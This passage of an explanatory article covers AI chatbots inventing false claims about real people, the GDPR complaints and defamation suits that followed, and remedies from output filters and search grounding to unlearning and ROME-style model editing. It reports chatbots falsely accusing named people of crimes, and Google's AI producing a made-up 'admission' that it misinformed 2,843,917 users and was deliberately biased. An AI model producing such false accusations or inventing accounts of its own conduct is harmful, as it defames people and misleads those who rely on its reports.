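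Lawyers also disagree about whether a hallucination counts as personal data. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, says the answer depends on whether the output appears factual or fictional. The text about Holmen gives his full name, a place, a date and a prison sentence, so it would be hard to read as fiction.

Neither case had ended by late 2026. The Austrian authority tried conciliation, then decided it didn't have sole jurisdiction. Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, and the case was still pending in October 2026. Ireland also took the lead on Holmen's complaint, which noyb still listed as pending in November. Italy fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 for several GDPR violations, but a court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border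 Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

### Defamation rulings

US courts have dealt with false claims about people under defamation law. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation. When he pasted in parts of the text, the summary was accurate. When he gave only a link, ChatGPT first said it couldn't open the link. After he tried repeatedly, it wrote that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters, as the group's treasurer, of embezzlement. The lawsuit was real and Walters was a spokesperson for the group, but he had never been its treasurer and the suit did not accuse him of anything.

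A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) sets out three grounds:

1. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't open the link and that its knowledge stopped at a certain date, and OpenAI's terms warned of errors. Riehl established within an hour and a half that the claim was false.
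2. Walters had no evidence that OpenAI was negligent. He argued that releasing a chatbot known to make mistakes was negligent in itself, but the court said this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the possibility.
3. Walters admitted that he had suffered no harm. He couldn't get punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction.

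The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the case is too weak to settle much. He notes that if warnings always defeat a claim, there is little point in bringing such a suit. The first ground depends heavily on the fact that Riehl had the real document and knew the organisation. A neighbour or employer who looked up Holmen would have had neither advantage.

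A Delaware judge has since allowed a stronger claim to proceed. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over 22 answers from August to October 2025. Among other things, its AI tools wrote that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had been convicted of assault in 2001, and that he had abused an ex-wife who doesn't exist. Google doesn't argue that any of this is true.

In July, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. The Georgia court had ruled after both sides gathered evidence, but in this case nothing yet showed which warnings Google's users had seen. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement. Starbuck says he warned Google, first in public posts from December 2023 and then in two letters that reached its legal department before the first of the 22 answers. If the responsible staff knew of the false claims and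 did nothing, that could be evidence of actual malice.

The ruling decides only that Starbuck's claims could succeed, and some of his evidence looks poor. He relies on responses in which Google's AI "admitted" that it gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately biased it against him. Google objected that he can't call the tool unreliable and then rely on what it writes. Adams accepted both of the AI's statements as possible at this early stage. But a model can generate an exact number of users without access to any record, just as it can generate an exact birth date, so Google's logs would be far better evidence.

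Google also argued that Starbuck should have explained how the company could have fixed the problem. Adams knew of no binding rule that required Starbuck to do so this early in the case. The question may well come up again at trial, and the answer depends on which remedies work.

### Why there is no entry to change

OpenAI explained part of the difficulty when it responded to a different complaint, from the Netherlands. It told the user that its training data doesn't link information to particular people and has no index like a search engine's, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025). OpenAI could search for an exact identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find every passage about a person.

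The parameters that help a model to produce a birth date also help it to produce many other facts. Even a perfect index of the training text wouldn't show where the model stores the date. The model can also give the date in answer to one question but not another. A developer therefore has to correct its behaviour over a range of questions.

The false date may also not be stored anywhere in the model. A model without a firm answer can give a different date each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did for Adam Kalai. Suppose a model gives 3 July a probability of 10% and spreads the other 90% over other wrong dates. If a developer removes 3 July, the model will give one of the others. The useful correction is to supply the right date or teach the model to say that it doesn't know.

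### Blocking a name or an answer

A developer can filter the model's output to block any answer containing a certain name. The filter works immediately and doesn't require retraining the model, but it removes true statements along with false ones. The privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik, who had asked OpenAI what data it held about him, wrote that the company at one point tried to comply by blocking output about him. He called this an obvious misunderstanding, since he had asked for access to his data.

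Names are also a poor way to identify people. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT said he had gone to prison in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. He never sued, according to 蕃新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026). In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error when it was about to write certain names, including "Brian Hood". A filter like this affects everyone with the same name, and it doesn't block a false statement that calls him "the mayor" instead.

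A narrower filter could use a second model to check each answer and remove only a false birth date or a criminal accusation. This would keep the true facts, but the second model would also make mistakes, like the automatic checkers that reject true claims.

Blocking a false statement with a filter does not change the model's parameters, so the statement can return if the developer removes the filter or offers the same model through another product without it.

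### Adding search or a stored correction

According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), ChatGPT now searches the web when someone asks who a person is, and it has stopped calling Holmen a murderer. Search gives the model text to copy from, so it no longer has to rely on its parameters. A page with Schrems's correct birth date would probably be enough for ChatGPT to answer correctly.

Search helps less with private people, because there may be no page about them. Whether the model then reports that it found nothing depends on its training. A search for Holmen will now return news reports about the false murder story, which the model has to interpret correctly. A search engine's own AI summaries can also be wrong. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is suing Google over a false claim in an AI search summary that the state's attorney general was suing the company.

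A developer can make a correction more reliable by storing the verified fact in a list. When a question mentions the person, the program adds the relevant line to the prompt, for instance "Max Schrems's date of birth is" followed by the right date. Like the database in the federation example, the list can be checked and changed by a clerk. The difficulty is recognising which questions need the line, including those that describe the person without naming them.

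Neither method changes the parameters. A user who turns search off, or a program that calls the model directly, may still get the old answer. In Holmen's case, noyb warns that the incorrect data may still be part of the model's dataset. The model may instead have produced the murder story from general patterns in crime reports, in which case there is no false document to erase.

### Retraining and fine-tuning

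Training a new model from scratch is the most thorough remedy and by far the most expensive. No developer would do it to correct one birth date, but developers regularly train new models and can change the data each time. OpenAI told the Dutch complainant that it would filter the person's verified data out of future training and would not train on content from their account. Without the second promise, a false answer in a saved conversation could become training text for the next model.

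Filtering can also make errors more likely. If a developer removes every passage with Holmen's name, the next model will have no information about him, but it may still write a biography when asked. For someone who wants accurate answers, adding correct text in varied wording to the training data may work better, as experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li suggest. Preventing answers altogether requires a model trained to decline questions about unfamiliar names.

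Fine-tuning, which noyb requested for Holmen, takes much less computing. A developer can train the model on questions about him paired with "I don't know". Training on a new fact is riskier. Gekhman and colleagues found that it can increase errors on other questions.

Fine-tuning may also hide information without removing it. In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues studied "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget particular text. When the methods also tried to preserve the model's other abilities, models kept about 21% of the material they should have forgotten. This rose to 83% when the researchers stored the parameters with less precision, a common way to reduce the computing resources a model needs, apparently because the training had changed the parameters so little that rounding undid much of it.

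### Editing the parameters directly

Model editing aims to change one fact without retraining. The best-known method is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced in the same paper as causal tracing. It treats one matrix $W$ in a feed-forward layer as a memory that turns a "key" into a "value". The key is the layer's pattern of activity at the end of a person's name, and the value is the information the layer then adds.

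To change a birthplace from Warsaw to Lima, the program first runs the name through the model in several contexts and averages the results to get its key, $k_*$. It then searches for a value, $v_*$, that makes the model answer "Lima". Finally, it replaces $W$ with

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1} k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*}$$

Here $C$, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia, describes which keys are common in ordinary text. The first bracket is the difference between the value the developer wants and the value the layer now gives. The rest directs the change towards this person's key and away from common ones. The change is "rank-one" because it is the product of one column and one row of numbers.

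Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, so the edit produces the chosen value for that key. The values for other keys change in proportion to those keys' overlap with $k_*$. If a teammate's key has an overlap of 0.1 by this measure, the edit also adds one-tenth of the difference to the teammate's value. That may be harmless after one edit, but the changes add up over many edits.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL by inserting false facts, so that the model couldn't have learned the answers in training. The new answer became more probable than the old one in all the direct tests and in 96% of the reworded ones. For similar entities, whose answers should not have changed, the true answer was more probable than the inserted one in 75% of tests, compared with 78% before the edit.

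A changed answer doesn't prove that an edit has deleted the old information from the model. In 2023, Patil, Hase and Bansal used ROME and similar methods to delete facts from GPT-J, then tried to recover them by rewording the question and by reading the model's intermediate layers. They succeeded up to 38% of the time. Such recovery would matter more for a home address than for an invented crime.

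#### Do related facts change too?

Facts about a person depend on one another. If a developer changes a footballer's birth year from 1988 to 1990, his age at every tournament should fall by two years, and he may no longer be older than a teammate. Researchers call these consequences ripple effects.

In 2023, Cohen, Biran and colleagues built a test of 5,000 edits to measure how changing one fact in a model affects related facts. The test asked about facts that should follow from each edit, facts about the same entity under other names, and facts that should stay the same. Editing methods, including ROME, averaged only 38% to 66%, depending on the model. Stating the new fact in the prompt gave the best scores, which is a good argument for storing a list of corrections.

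Zhong, Wu and colleagues found a larger gap in the same year with questions that combine several facts. For example, a model updated with a new British prime minister should also change its answer about the prime minister's spouse. After ROME edits, GPT-J usually gave the new fact when asked directly, but it answered only about 8% of the combined questions correctly, compared with about 43% for the original facts before editing. Letting the model reason step by step helped, but accuracy stayed below 20%.

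These results fit the account of recall in which a name prompts the model to retrieve separate attributes. ROME changes what the model retrieves from the name for one kind of question. It doesn't change an age that the model learned as a separate fact, and the model uses a different computation to name a person from a birth date. A corrected biography could therefore contain a new false detail, such as an age that no longer matches the corrected birth year.

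#### What many edits do to a model

A company with millions of users would have to make many corrections, which ROME wasn't designed to do. Its successor MEMIT, also by Meng and colleagues, makes many edits at once and spreads the changes over several layers. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT had a combined score of 86 out of 100 for new facts, rewordings and unrelated facts, while ROME had 50.

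However, corrections arrive over time, and making edits one after another is harder. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli reported in 2024 that models edited with ROME or MEMIT gradually lost earlier edits and other abilities, then failed suddenly. A single ROME edit could sometimes ruin the whole model. Gupta and colleagues later traced these sudden failures to ROME's code, which used two slightly different versions of the key. Fixing this prevented the sudden failures but not the gradual loss.

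AlphaEdit (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) restricts each weight change to directions that barely affect a sample of the model's existing knowledge. The table shows the percentage of tests that Llama 3 8B passed after 2,000 edits, made in batches of 100.

| | New fact | New fact, reworded | Similar entities unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 8 | 11 | 89 |
| MEMIT | 66 | 65 | 52 |
| AlphaEdit | 99 | 94 | 68 |

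AlphaEdit inserted nearly all the new facts, but the share of tests passed on similar entities fell by 21 percentage points. For a developer correcting athletes' birth dates, those similar entities would be other athletes. Another method from 2025, UltraEdit, could make a million edits to one model and still score well on the usual tests.

Those tests are easier than real use. Wanli Yang and colleagues showed in 2025 that many of them give the model the correct beginning of an answer while scoring the rest. If the right date is "15 June", the program supplies "15" before it checks "June", even if the model would have written "3 July" on its own. When the researchers let edited models answer ordinary questions freely, the average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. The methods they tested failed badly after only 1,000 edits made in sequence.

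Editing the model is therefore useful for research, but it doesn't reliably stop a chatbot from making a claim about someone. When only a birth date is wrong, a stored correction is easier to check and reverse.

### Testing whether a correction holds

A few correct answers don't show that a false statement is gone. If a chatbot still makes it in 5% of answers, a tester has a 36% chance of missing it in 20 independent tries. With 59 tries, that chance falls below 5%. The tries should include different wordings, questions that describe the person without naming them, and questions about related facts, such as age. A developer should run them with search on and off, and again for each new model.

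The person described can do less, but should save the false answer with its date and report it to the company in writing. Walters's failure to ask for a correction counted against him, while Starbuck's letters helped his case survive. OpenAI also has a form for requesting the removal of personal data, although The Decoder judged that it would only limit the damage. It is best to name the exact false claim and attach a source for the correct one, because the company may respond to a general request to remove personal data by only blocking the name.
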